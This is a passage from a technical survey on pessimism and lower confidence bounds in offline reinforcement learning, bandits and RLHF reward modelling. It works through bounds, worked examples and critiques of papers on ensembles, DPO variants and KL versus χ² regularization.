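The rows for c = 0 and c = 1 are the earlier bounds for the highest-average rule and the LCB algorithm. Above c = 1, the bound grows again, but slowly. Doubling a valid penalty raises the bound from 2b(a\*) to at most 3b(a\*), which 2.25 times as much data would offset. Too narrow a penalty can do much more harm, which helps explain why theorists are willing to use wide ones.

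The bound for the impossible entry would be −0.25, but the loss can't be negative because no arm can beat the best one. For any c above 1, a nonnegative loss requires b(â) ≤ b(a\*)(c+1)/(c−1). The chosen arm must have at least a ninth as many records as the best arm at c = 2, and at least a quarter as many at c = 3. As c grows, the rule approaches picking the arm with the most records, regardless of its rewards.

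These bounds don't show that c = 1 works best on a given problem. Buckman and colleagues remark that the best amount of pessimism usually lies between none and the full penalty. The intervals may also be wider than necessary, in which case a smaller c can still give valid ones.

Changing the confidence level varies the penalty's width only within a narrow range. With ten arms, lowering the failure probability δ from 0.05 to 0.001 widens the penalty by 29%. Even at δ = 1, where there is no guarantee, the penalty is still 71% as wide as at δ = 0.05. To halve the width at δ = 0.05, the clinic would have to set δ to 4.5, which is not a valid probability. To double it, the clinic would have to set δ to about 8 in ten billion.

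### An example where δ decides

This range is narrow, but the penalty chosen within it can change which treatment is selected. Suppose treatment A has 400 records with an average reward of 0.60, and treatment B has 40 records with an average of 0.75.

| δ | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.532 | 0.535 | B |
| 0.05 | 0.526 | 0.516 | A |
| 0.01 | 0.513 | 0.476 | A |

The choice of treatment changes at δ ≈ 0.085, so two clinics with the same records can cite the same theorem and still give patients different treatments, B at 90% confidence and A at 95%.

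Neither confidence level is the probability that the chosen treatment is better. If rewards are 0 or 1 and every average reward is equally plausible beforehand, then given the records, B is about 97% likely to be better, with an expected advantage of 0.14. The clinic that uses 95% confidence gives up this expected advantage for a higher guaranteed reward.

The union bound also produces an odd result when a third treatment enters the comparison. The multiplier grows, and the clinic with 90% confidence switches from B to A, even if the third treatment is plainly the worst. The clinic hasn't learned anything about A or B, but its 90% confidence now has to cover one more interval.

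If the averages stayed the same, the clinic would switch to B with enough data. At δ = 0.05, it would need 14% more records of each treatment. At δ = 1/N, it would need a little more than twice as many records as it has now.

### When the best arm has most of the records

For C\* below 2, the best arm makes up more than half of the data distribution. A rule that ignores the rewards and picks the most-played arm then fails only if chance reduces the best arm's share of the records to half or less. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that its average loss is at most

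$$\exp\left(-N\left[\log\frac{C^*}{2} + \frac12\log\frac{1}{C^*-1}\right]\right)$$

For C\* = 1.5, this bound is 0.003 with 100 records and about 3 × 10⁻²⁶ with 1,000. The LCB algorithm's bound with two arms, 1,000 records and δ = 1/N is 0.23. No algorithm can beat an exponential rate in this class, although the exponents in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 12 at C\* = 1.5.

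Picking the most-played arm works very badly on other datasets. At C\* = 6, the best arm may have only a sixth of the records, and this rule then almost always picks another arm.

A very wide penalty turns the LCB algorithm into the most-played rule, but Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that no intermediate width works well for both kinds of data. In their problem with C\* = 1.5, the best arm always gives a reward of 1/2. The inferior arm, which has a third of the records, gives 1 slightly less than half the time and 0 otherwise. The LCB algorithm chooses the inferior arm when that arm's average is high enough to overcome its larger penalty. The chance of that falls no faster than exponentially in β². Making errors exponentially rare in N therefore requires β to grow like √N, which stops the penalties from shrinking as the dataset grows.

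In the two-armed problem with C\* = 6, the better arm has a sixth of the records and gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise, while the other arm always gives slightly less than 1/2. At the expected counts, the better arm's penalty is larger by about 1.35β/√N. If the gap between the means is smaller than that, the algorithm picks the wrong arm at least half the time. Its worst-case loss is therefore at least of order β/√N, which does not shrink if β grows like √N. Even with the compromise β = N^(1/4), halving the loss takes sixteen times the data instead of about four.

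A better algorithm could not avoid this conflict either. Suppose arm 1 always gives 1/2 and has two thirds of the records, while arm 2 gives 1 with probability 0.4 in one problem and 0.6 in another. C\* is 1.5 in the first problem and 3 in the second. By Stein's lemma, a standard result on hypothesis tests, any rule that reliably picks arm 2 in the second problem must also pick it in the first with probability at least roughly exp(−0.027N). The most-played rule errs in the first problem with probability only about exp(−0.059N). A rule that matched this error rate would therefore almost always choose arm 1 in the second problem too, and lose 0.1 however much data it had.

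Knowing that C\* is below 2 would therefore help in a bandit, even though the LCB algorithm doesn't need C\* for its usual guarantee. The conflict disappears with two or more kinds of patient, because the best possible worst-case loss then doesn't fall exponentially, even with expert data. A multiplier of order √(log N) then makes the LCB algorithm near-optimal for every C\*.

### What the large constants are for

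The penalty behind that result for contextual bandits, with δ = 1/N, is √(L/N(s, a)), where L = 2000 log(2S|𝒜|N). The intervals would hold with a constant of 1/2 instead of 2000. Most of the extra width is there to make the algorithm imitate the doctors in states where one action dominates the records.

If the best action has more than L records in some state, its penalty is below 1 and its score is above −1. A rival with at most L/40 records has a penalty of at least 6.3, so its score is below −5 even if every recorded reward was 1. The counts alone determine the choice. The chance that the counts are misleading is roughly exp(−L/200), and the 2000 turns this into the tenth power of 1/(2S|𝒜|N), which is small enough to ignore. (Rivals with more records need a separate argument, which also relies on the wide penalty.)

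For sequences of decisions, Jin, Yang and Wang left the constant c unspecified in PEVI's multiplier, c·dH√(log(2dHK/δ)). *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies PEVI to data pooled from several environments when the learner can't tell which environment each record came from. Its bound for PEVI also contains an unspecified constant.

A statement about rates can leave the constant c unspecified, but a clinic needs a value for it to run the algorithm. Even with c = 1, the multiplier is about 850 for ten features, twenty visits, 10,000 patients and δ = 0.05. Lowering δ to 0.001 raises it by only 10%. Nearly all of the width comes from the factor dH.

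### Penalties for neural networks

The experiments in earlier sections used much narrower penalties than the theorems require. With neural networks, the theorems don't give a penalty that can be scaled down, because there is no obvious count N(s, a). Researchers often train several networks on the same data and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use two networks to estimate the value of an action. Their lower confidence bound is the average of the two estimates minus β times half the gap between them. They set β = 1 in every test environment, which makes the bound equal to the smaller estimate. If the two errors were independent and each was equally likely to be positive or negative, the smaller estimate would lie below the true value 75% of the time. But both networks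 learn from the same records and can share the same mistake, so 75% is not a reliable confidence level.

With more networks, the size of the ensemble acts as the multiplier. SAC-N uses the lowest of N estimates, where N is now the number of networks. If the estimates have independent normal errors, the lowest of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations below their mean, and the lowest of fifty is 2.2 below. Adding networks therefore increases the pessimism even without new data.

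*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) tries to put this disagreement on a calibrated scale with conformal prediction, which finds error margins without assuming a particular distribution. The method sets aside 20% of the records and, for each one, measures the gap between the estimated value of the current state and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It then takes the margin that covers 90% of these errors, so its nominal δ is 0.1. The method divides the disagreement by this margin to set how cautiously it estimates each state's value.

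The 90% applies to errors on new records drawn from the same data, so it does not ensure that a policy's true value lies above a lower bound in 90% of datasets. The method also subtracts a global penalty, κ times the disagreement among the networks. Conformal calibration does not determine κ, and Upadhyay set it to 0 on two of the nine benchmark tasks and 0.5 on the other seven.

The tasks come from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, and involve making simulated robots run or hop. On the benchmark's scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Upadhyay varied κ on four of the tasks, with one training run per setting.

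| κ | HalfCheetah, medium | Hopper, medium | Hopper, replay | Walker2d, medium | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.7 | 45.4 | 58.1 | 82.5 | 57.7 |
| 0.5 | 45.4 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 77.4 | 54.5 |
| 1 | 45.8 | 54.9 | 13.7 | 77.4 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 44.5 | 50.1 | 16.7 | 69.8 | 45.3 |

"Medium" data come from a moderately good policy, and "replay" data from the whole course of training up to that level. On Hopper, a κ of 1 gave the best result with medium data, but with replay data it cut the score from 58.1 to 13.7. Smaller differences in the table mean little, because two runs with κ = 0 and apparently the same settings scored 82.5 and 74.7 on Walker2d.

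Upadhyay concludes that κ has to differ between tasks. The experiment supports this conclusion better than it supports the particular values used. The table's scores for κ = 0 on Hopper replay and κ = 0.5 elsewhere average 57.2, no better than using κ = 0 throughout. The full method's reported average is 59.4, but its scores on HalfCheetah and on Hopper with medium data are identical to those for κ = 1, not κ = 0.5.

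It is also hard to attribute the method's results to the calibration itself. On Hopper replay, the full method scored 59.3 and the version without calibration scored 16.1, but the full method used κ = 0 and the uncalibrated run used κ = 1. With calibration and κ = 1, the score was 13.7. Across all nine tasks, the full method averaged 85.2, compared with a published 81.6 for the method it builds on, so the combination may well be useful even if δ explains little of its success.

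### Choosing the multiplier from the data

Buckman and colleagues point out that penalties are hard to tune offline because the natural way to compare them is to try out the policy each one produces, which an offline learner cannot do. They consider shrinking the penalty as the dataset grows, but argue that a principled schedule would need a measure of uncertainty, which the learner could then use directly.

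Jin, Ren and colleagues chose β by cross-validation, which is possible for single decisions when the behavior policy's action probabilities are known. The learner fits a policy for each candidate β on part of the data, then estimates each policy's value by reweighting the remaining records.

Held-out records of a treatment can be as scarce as the original ones. In the example with 400 records of treatment A and 40 of treatment B, setting aside half leaves 20 records of B for validation. If one penalty selects A and another selects B, choosing between them by their held-out averages applies the highest-average rule again, to an even smaller sample. Cross-validation reduces the risk of overestimation by comparing a few candidates instead of every policy, but it cannot make up for missing coverage.

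This is harder with sequences of decisions, because reweighting has to account for every action in a patient's history. The main text of *UNIQ* describes choosing κ by returns on held-out data. But those are the returns of the policies that collected the data, and estimating a new policy's return is itself an offline learning problem. The appendix instead explains the two values of κ by dataset type, and Upadhyay leaves automatic selection to future work.

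The best multiplier can also depend on where the clinic will use the policy, and the dataset may not include that information. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares four policies trained on the same data with different balances between predicted reward and uncertainty. The most pessimistic policy did best when the policies continued learning on the original task, but the most optimistic one did best on a new task with altered dynamics and rewards. The same reversal appeared in four controlled settings with different tasks and data quality.

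Many methods express this balance as predicted reward minus λ times uncertainty. Choosing λ by the results of later learning takes a lot of work, because it means training a policy for each candidate value and testing it on the new task. There are also some compromises that no λ selects. Suppose three policies have predicted rewards of 10, 4 and 0 and uncertainties of 10, 5 and 0. The second policy never scores highest, because the first does when λ is below 1 and the third does when λ is above 1.

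The paper's method, HiP3, therefore trains a pool of policies with different balances and chooses among them only once the learner can interact with the environment. A contextual bandit algorithm then picks a policy at each step, based on the current state and the rewards so far. HiP3 had the best average results among the methods tested on both the original and the new tasks, but it selects the level of pessimism using data that a purely offline learner doesn't have.

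## Pessimism about rewards learned from human comparisons

In every setting so far, the learner has known the rewards or had a record of them. Nobody can directly record the reward of a written answer, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons to train language models. It first trains a reward model to predict people's choices, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

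Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, treat learning from human comparisons as a contextual bandit in which the state s is a prompt and the action a is a whole answer. They ask when the policy that maximizes the fitted reward can fail, and whether using a lower confidence bound prevents this failure.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

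The usual model of people's choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If answers a and b to prompt s have rewards r(s, a) and r(s, b), then

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b \mid s) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-[r(s,a)-r(s,b)]\right)}$$

Two equally good answers each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

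Maximum likelihood picks the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. If one answer wins 73 of 100 comparisons with another, for example, the estimated gap is about 1. Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is linear in d known features, r(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀθ\*. For a language model, the features can be what remains of a pretrained network's output after removing its last layer. With n comparisons, the fitted coefficients are

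$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\|\theta\|\le B}\ \sum_{i=1}^n \log\left(1+\exp(-x_i^\top\theta)\right)$$

where x_i is the feature vector of the preferred answer minus that of the other answer, and B is a known limit on the length of θ\*.

People sometimes rank K answers at once. For InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI split each ranking into K(K−1)/2 pairs and fitted the reward model to those pairs. Zhu and colleagues proved that this method works, but that maximizing the likelihood of the whole ranking makes better use of large datasets. In their simulations with rankings of four and nine answers, the whole-ranking estimate had smaller errors, and its advantage was larger with nine.

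The formula depends only on differences between the answers' rewards. Adding 5 to every reward would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level of the rewards.

When rewards are learned from comparisons, coverage depends on which answers were compared with each other as well as how often each appears. Suppose people compare answer A with B 10,000 times and C with D 10,000 times. Each answer appears in 10,000 records, but without shared features there is no evidence on whether A is better than C. If people also compare B with C, the data link all four answers. The gap in reward between A and C is then the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C, and the errors of the two estimates accumulate.

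### The confidence ellipsoid

Let Σ be the average of x_i x_iᵀ over the comparisons. It plays the part of PEVI's matrix Λ_h, but with differences between answers in place of the answers themselves. Zhu and colleagues proved that for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1−δ,

$$\left\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{1/2}(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\right\|_2 \le \rho, \qquad \rho = C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}$$

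for some unspecified constant C. The coefficients that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around θ̂. It is narrow in directions where the compared answers often differed, and wide in directions where they rarely did.

The number γ measures how informative a comparison is in the worst case. If no two answers' rewards differ by more than M, then γ = 1/(2 + e^M + e^(−M)), the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at a gap of M. The slope is small at large gaps because the better answer almost always wins, so its win rate is nearly the same whether the gap is 8 or 10. γ falls from 0.105 for M = 2 to 0.000045 for M = 10, which makes the radius about 2,300 times as large.

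The failure probability δ barely affects the radius ρ when there are many features. With d = 2,048, typical for a small language model, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 increases ρ by about 0.1%, ignoring the λ term.

### The pessimistic policy

Let φ̄(π) be the average feature vector of the answers that policy π gives. The method of Zhu and colleagues, pessimistic maximum likelihood, chooses the policy with the highest value of

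$$\hat J(\pi) = (\bar\phi(\pi)-v)^\top\hat\theta - \rho\left\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi(\pi)-v)\right\|_2$$

where v is a fixed reference vector. This is the policy's lowest value, relative to v, over all coefficients in the ellipsoid. As in Bellman-consistent pessimism, one worst case applies to all prompts together.

The four-line proof for bandits carries over once more. With probability at least 1−δ, the loss is at most

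$$2\rho\left\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi(\pi^*)-v)\right\|_2$$

so only the best policy needs good coverage, and any other policy can take its place as the comparison.

The lower bound is for v = 0 and λ = 0 and covers problems in which the norm in this expression is at most Λ. When d is above 6, Λ is at least 2 and n is at least of order dΛ², every algorithm has a worst-case loss of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n). In the hard problems, one of the two leading answers to each prompt rarely appears in a comparison, so the data cannot show which of the two is better.

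For fixed B and δ and bounded features, the two bounds match up to a constant. But the lower bound doesn't contain γ, and its hard problems have small rewards, so it doesn't show that large gaps must weaken the guarantee so much. The class also measures coverage by ordinary length. In the earlier comparison of balls and cubes, an ellipsoid was optimal for this measure but not adaptive.

The same analysis applies when people compare whole sequences of actions, with features summed over the steps. The possible gap then grows with the number of steps, so γ can shrink exponentially. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* gives a later guarantee for such data that requires coverage only of the best policy's states and actions, whereas many analyses of preference data require coverage of the best policy's whole sequences.

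### The reference answer

The vector v is necessary because comparisons don't determine the level of rewards. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two answers, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The answers share the first feature, so comparing them provides no information about its coefficient. With v = 0, the penalty includes this uncertainty and grows without limit as λ approaches zero, even though the better answer may be clear from the data. If v is the feature vector of the second answer, the shared feature cancels and the norm is at most 1.

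Subtracting v never changes which policy has the highest estimated reward, but it can change which has the highest lower bound. Suppose policy B's estimated reward is 0.2 higher than policy A's, with a margin of error of 0.3 on the difference.

| Reference | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.1 | A |
| B | −0.5 | 0 | B |

The reference answer has no penalty, so the method keeps it unless the evidence for another answer is strong enough. ARMOR treats its reference policy the same way. If v is the average feature vector of an existing policy, the learned policy is no worse than that policy with probability at least 1−δ.

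Zhu and colleagues recommend setting v to the most common feature vector in the data, because more answers are then well covered. The confidence level doesn't determine v, but in the table the choice of v matters more than any reasonable change in δ.

### Where plain maximum likelihood fails

To show that the penalty is needed, Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt and four answers. The true coefficients are (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

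| Answer | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Of the n comparisons, n−1 are between answers 1 and 2, and one is between answers 2 and 3. The best answer, answer 4, never appears, but the data still cover it well relative to answer 3, because answers 3 and 4 differ only in the second feature, as answers 1 and 2 do.

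The single comparison of answers 2 and 3 is the only evidence about the first feature. Answer 2 is worse by 1 but wins with probability 27%. When it wins, maximum likelihood typically makes the first coefficient positive, and the policy with the highest estimated reward gives answer 1 or 2. That loses at least 1 compared with answer 4, so the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n > 1. More data don't help because they only compare answers 1 and 2. As in the bandit where choosing the highest average fails, the share of informative data shrinks as n grows.

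The fitted coefficients still converge to the truth in the ellipsoid's norm, because that norm weights the squared error in the first coefficient by only 1/n. A reward model can therefore predict nearly all the comparisons well and still lead to a bad policy.

With answer 3 as the reference, the penalty is about ρ for answer 4 and about ρ√n for answers 1 and 2. When λ is negligible, ρ is proportional to 1/√n, so the penalty shrinks with n for answer 4 but not for answers 1 and 2. A policy that avoids answers 1 and 2 loses at most 0.1, by giving answer 3, and with enough data it can give answer 4.

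Zhu and colleagues simulated this problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each sample size 100 times. The estimated coefficients converged, but the policy without pessimism remained poor, while the pessimistic policy's loss fell toward zero. The problem was designed to make maximum likelihood fail, so the simulation doesn't show how often real preference data have this form.

### Ensembles in place of the ellipsoid

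Most reward models are neural networks whose features change during training. Zhu and colleagues extended their confidence bound to nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound includes a term that doesn't vanish as n grows. Practical methods therefore use other measures of uncertainty.

One of these methods keeps the geometry of the ellipsoid. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to compress each answer into a few features that predict preference. They then penalize answers that lie far from those the language model gave before reinforcement learning, scaling the distance by how much those earlier answers vary in each direction. They show that this is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in the compressed space. Across 4 language models and 15 datasets, the answers that exploited flaws in the reward model were consistently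 outliers by this distance. However, the distance depends on which answers the earlier model tended to give, whereas Σ depends on which differences between answers people have judged.

More often, researchers train several reward models and penalize disagreement. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores of k models:

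- the average score
- the lowest score
- the average score minus a multiple of the variance between the models

Overoptimization means that the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward falls. To measure it, Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgment. This model labeled the comparisons they used to train ensembles of five smaller models, and it later scored the answers. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

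In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. In tests with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles that used the lowest score or a variance penalty showed no overoptimization, while those that used the average score did when labels were noisy. With noisy labels, the ensembles improved final performance by up to about 75% over single reward models.

Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The two pessimistic scores reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for departing from the initial model. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably reduced performance.

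The lowest of five scores has no reliable confidence level, like the smaller of two value estimates in the previous section. Coste and colleagues trained all five models on the same data, changing only the random initialization of the last layer and the order of the data. Disagreement between such models reflects the randomness of training, while the failure probability δ concerns how the estimate would change if people had made a different set of comparisons.

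Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that one formula includes all three scores. If the reward of an answer has a probability distribution p, the pessimistic reward is

$$\tilde r = -\tau\log \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[e^{-r/\tau}\right]$$

This is the lowest average reward an adversary can achieve by changing p, when each change adds a penalty proportional to τ. It approaches the average reward as τ grows and the lowest reward as τ approaches zero. If the rewards are normally distributed with variance σ², it equals the average minus σ²/(2τ).

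The variance penalty can work badly for other distributions. Suppose eight of ten models score an answer 1 and two score it −1, so the average is 0.6.

| τ | Exact formula | Average minus variance/(2τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.96 |

At τ = 0.1, the variance penalty gives a score far below the lowest score from any model in the ensemble. The variance is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble. With five models, its relative error is about 71%, and reducing that to 10% would take about 200 models. Hahami and colleagues propose setting τ to the weight on departures from the initial model, which removes a free parameter. They do this for simplicity and acknowledge that the two parameters have different roles. They also note that the formula's accuracy depends on how well p is calibrated.

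Later experiments were less favorable to ensembles than those of Coste and colleagues. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human comparisons and found several flaws in reward models that the policy still exploited when the models were combined in an ensemble. Ensembles worked better when their members differed in pretraining. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that ensembles are limited because disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the members share. If every model overrates long answers, the models will agree on those answers and all their scores will be too high.

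The choice of score may also matter less than the first results suggested. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which repeats the cycle of collecting preferences and training, found that different ways of combining reward models performed similarly. One network with three output layers takes less compute than three separate networks, and in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) it achieved about the same true reward.

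### An ensemble whose size depends on δ

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it can also overoptimize. DPO relies on the fact that, given a penalty for departing from an initial model, every reward function has exactly one best policy. The policy's probabilities therefore imply a reward for each answer, up to a constant for each prompt.

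In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) present PEPO, which splits the comparisons into L separate parts and trains one policy on each. PEPO also shrinks the gaps each policy learns from its comparisons. It then puts the policies on a common scale and gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest that any policy assigns it.

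For example, suppose one policy gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. If we ignore the rescaling, the lowest values for the three answers are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, so PEPO gives the answers with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The first answer's probability falls from 0.6 under the first policy to 0.2 under PEPO because the second policy gives it only 0.1.

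Because the policies learn from separate data, their disagreement does reflect which comparisons people happened to make. With X prompts and A possible answers, Barla and colleagues proved that

$$L = \left\lceil \tfrac{7}{2}\log\left(XA^2/\delta\right)\right\rceil$$

policies are enough to make the implied rewards pessimistic with probability at least 1−δ. The formula is what one would get if each policy had about a one-in-four chance of underestimating any given gap, since all L would then fail to do so with probability 0.75^L. Adding policies leaves less data for each, so the best L is the smallest one that ensures pessimism.

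With N comparisons, the loss is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^* e^{R_{\max}} XA^2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

up to logarithms and powers of R_max, the largest possible reward. Here C\* is an average coverage ratio for the best policy, which is never larger than the maximum used elsewhere. The exponential factor again reflects how little a one-sided comparison reveals, and Barla and colleagues cite a conjecture that offline methods cannot avoid it.

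The theorem covers tabular problems. If answers are whole texts, A is so large that the bound is useless. With 100 prompts, ten possible answers each and δ = 0.05, L is 43 policies, but the experiments used only two or three for the main models. No valid δ gives an L that small, even with one prompt and two answers. On two 7-billion-parameter models, performance declined when L was larger because each policy had less data.

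PEPO still performed well in experiments. In tests against the initial models, DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes through the data and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and leveled off. At its best point, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with an initial Llama model. Two earlier pessimistic methods, whose guarantees assume knowledge of how the recorded answers were generated, won 70.7% and 69.7%. PEPO's advantage shows that separate data and a worst-case rule are useful in practice, but L was chosen by tuning rather than from a confidence level.

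### When annotators differ in reliability

The Bradley-Terry formula treats all annotators as equally reliable. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) multiplies the reward gap in the formula by a factor σ(x) that depends on the annotator's characteristics x, such as age or familiarity with language models. If σ(x) is large, the annotator nearly always picks the better answer; if it is zero, the annotator chooses at random; and if it is negative, the annotator tends to pick the worse answer. In this model, annotators can differ in how reliably they recognize the better answer, but the same answer is better for all of them.

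The method alternates between fitting the reward coefficients and fitting the reliability coefficients. The theory assumes that both functions are linear in known, bounded features and that part of σ(x) is known, since otherwise the scale of the rewards could not be distinguished from the scale of reliability. It also assumes that the data vary enough in every direction, that the two sets of coefficients interact only weakly, and that the algorithm starts close to the true coefficients.

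Under these assumptions, the errors of the fitted coefficients approach a normal distribution as the number of comparisons n grows. This gives an approximate lower bound for the reward of each answer:

$$\hat r(s,a) - q\sqrt{\frac{\phi(s,a)^\top S^2\phi(s,a)}{n}}$$

Here S² is the estimated covariance matrix of the coefficient errors, multiplied by n, and q is the usual multiplier for a normal distribution, 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. The pessimistic best-of-N rule generates N answers and picks the one with the highest lower bound. Liu, Lu and Sun proved that for large enough n, the rule's average loss compared with the best of the N answers is at most of order 1/√n with probability at least 1−δ−1/n, and depends on how well the data cover those best answers.

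The multiplier q has a definite value, unlike the unspecified constant C, but the theorem only establishes that some significance level is strict enough. That level depends on the number of coefficients and on δ, because the proof requires a set that contains all the coefficients at once. For 2,048 reward coefficients and δ = 0.05, the normal approximation gives a multiplier of about 46, compared with 1.96 at the usual 95% level for a single answer. A union bound over 128 answers to one prompt would need a multiplier of only about 3.5. So the 95% level is correct for one answer chosen in advance, but not for the answer that the rule selects.

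In simulations with three reward coefficients and 200 to 600 comparisons, the nominal 95% intervals for rewards contained the true value 92% to 95% of the time. The application to language models is much more demanding, with 2,048 features and about 34,000 training comparisons, or about 17 per reward coefficient. The comparisons come from PRISM, a dataset of judgments by 1,500 people in 75 countries.

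Liu, Lu and Sun generated 128 answers to each of 805 prompts and used a separate reward model to judge the selected answers.

| N | Highest estimate | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The lower bound did better for every N, by 0.7% to 2.2%. Adding pessimism to three other best-of-N rules helped in 12 of 15 comparisons. The paper reports no standard errors for these scores, so the smaller differences may be noise.

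Pessimism did not prevent overoptimization here. When the number of answers to choose from, N, rose from 40 to 128, the ordinary rule's score fell by 50.5 and the pessimistic rule's score fell by 50.1.

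## Regularization as pessimism when optimizing a learned reward

A lower confidence bound needs a measure of uncertainty for every answer, which is hard to get from a neural reward model. Most RLHF systems use a simpler safeguard, a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, which is usually the language model before reinforcement learning. They look for the policy with the highest value of

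$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\hat r(y)\right] - \beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where r̂ is the reward model's score for an answer y and D measures how far the policy has moved. In this section, β is the weight on that distance. The usual choice of D is the KL divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers that π gives. Nothing in this penalty refers to the reward model's errors, so whether it can stand in for a confidence bound depends on how D relates to them.

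### Coverage and the reward model's error

Take a single prompt, and let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on answers from the reference model. A new policy gives different answers, on which the error may be larger. How much larger depends on the average coverage ratio

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

which is never above the maximum ratio used in most earlier sections. If r\* is the true reward, then

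$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|\hat r-r^*| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}|\hat r-r^*|\right] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^2\right]}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[(\hat r-r^*)^2\right]} = \sqrt{C^\pi\varepsilon^2}$$

The first step reweights the reference model's answers, and the second is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The last step holds because averaging the squared ratio over the reference model's answers equals averaging the ratio over the policy's answers. For example, a policy that always gives an answer the reference model gives 1% of the time has a coverage ratio of 100. If ε is 0.02, its estimated reward can be off by up to 0.2.

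The χ² divergence is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference model's answers, which equals (C^π − 1)/2. A χ² penalty therefore penalizes the same coverage ratio that appears in the error bound. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, built a training method on this link.

The KL divergence uses the logarithm of the ratio, so rare but extreme departures add little to it. Suppose the reward model's only error is to overrate by 1 an answer that the reference model gives one time in a million, so ε is 0.001. Policy A gives that answer 10% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Policy B is the reference model restricted to a set of accurately scored answers that make up about 35% of its output.

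| Policy | KL divergence | Coverage ratio | Error bound | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.06 | 10,001 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 1.06 | 2.9 | 0.0017 | 0 |

A KL penalty treats the two policies alike, although A's estimated reward is much less reliable.

### From an error bound to a penalty

Subtracting √(C^π ε²) from a policy's estimated reward gives a lower bound on its true reward. The χ² penalty replaces the square root with something linear in C^π, using the fact that for any β > 0,

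$$\sqrt{C^\pi\varepsilon^2} \le \frac{\beta}{2}C^\pi + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}$$

The last term is the same for every policy. Maximizing the χ²-regularized reward therefore maximizes a lower bound on the true reward, and the four-line proof for bandits applies once more. If C\* is the coverage ratio of the policy π\* we want to compete with, the learned policy satisfies

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi) \le \sqrt{C^*\varepsilon^2} + \frac{\beta}{2}C^* + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}$$

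Setting β = √(ε²/C\*) makes the right-hand side 2√(C\*ε²). This is twice the error bound of π\*, just as the LCB algorithm loses at most twice the best arm's penalty.

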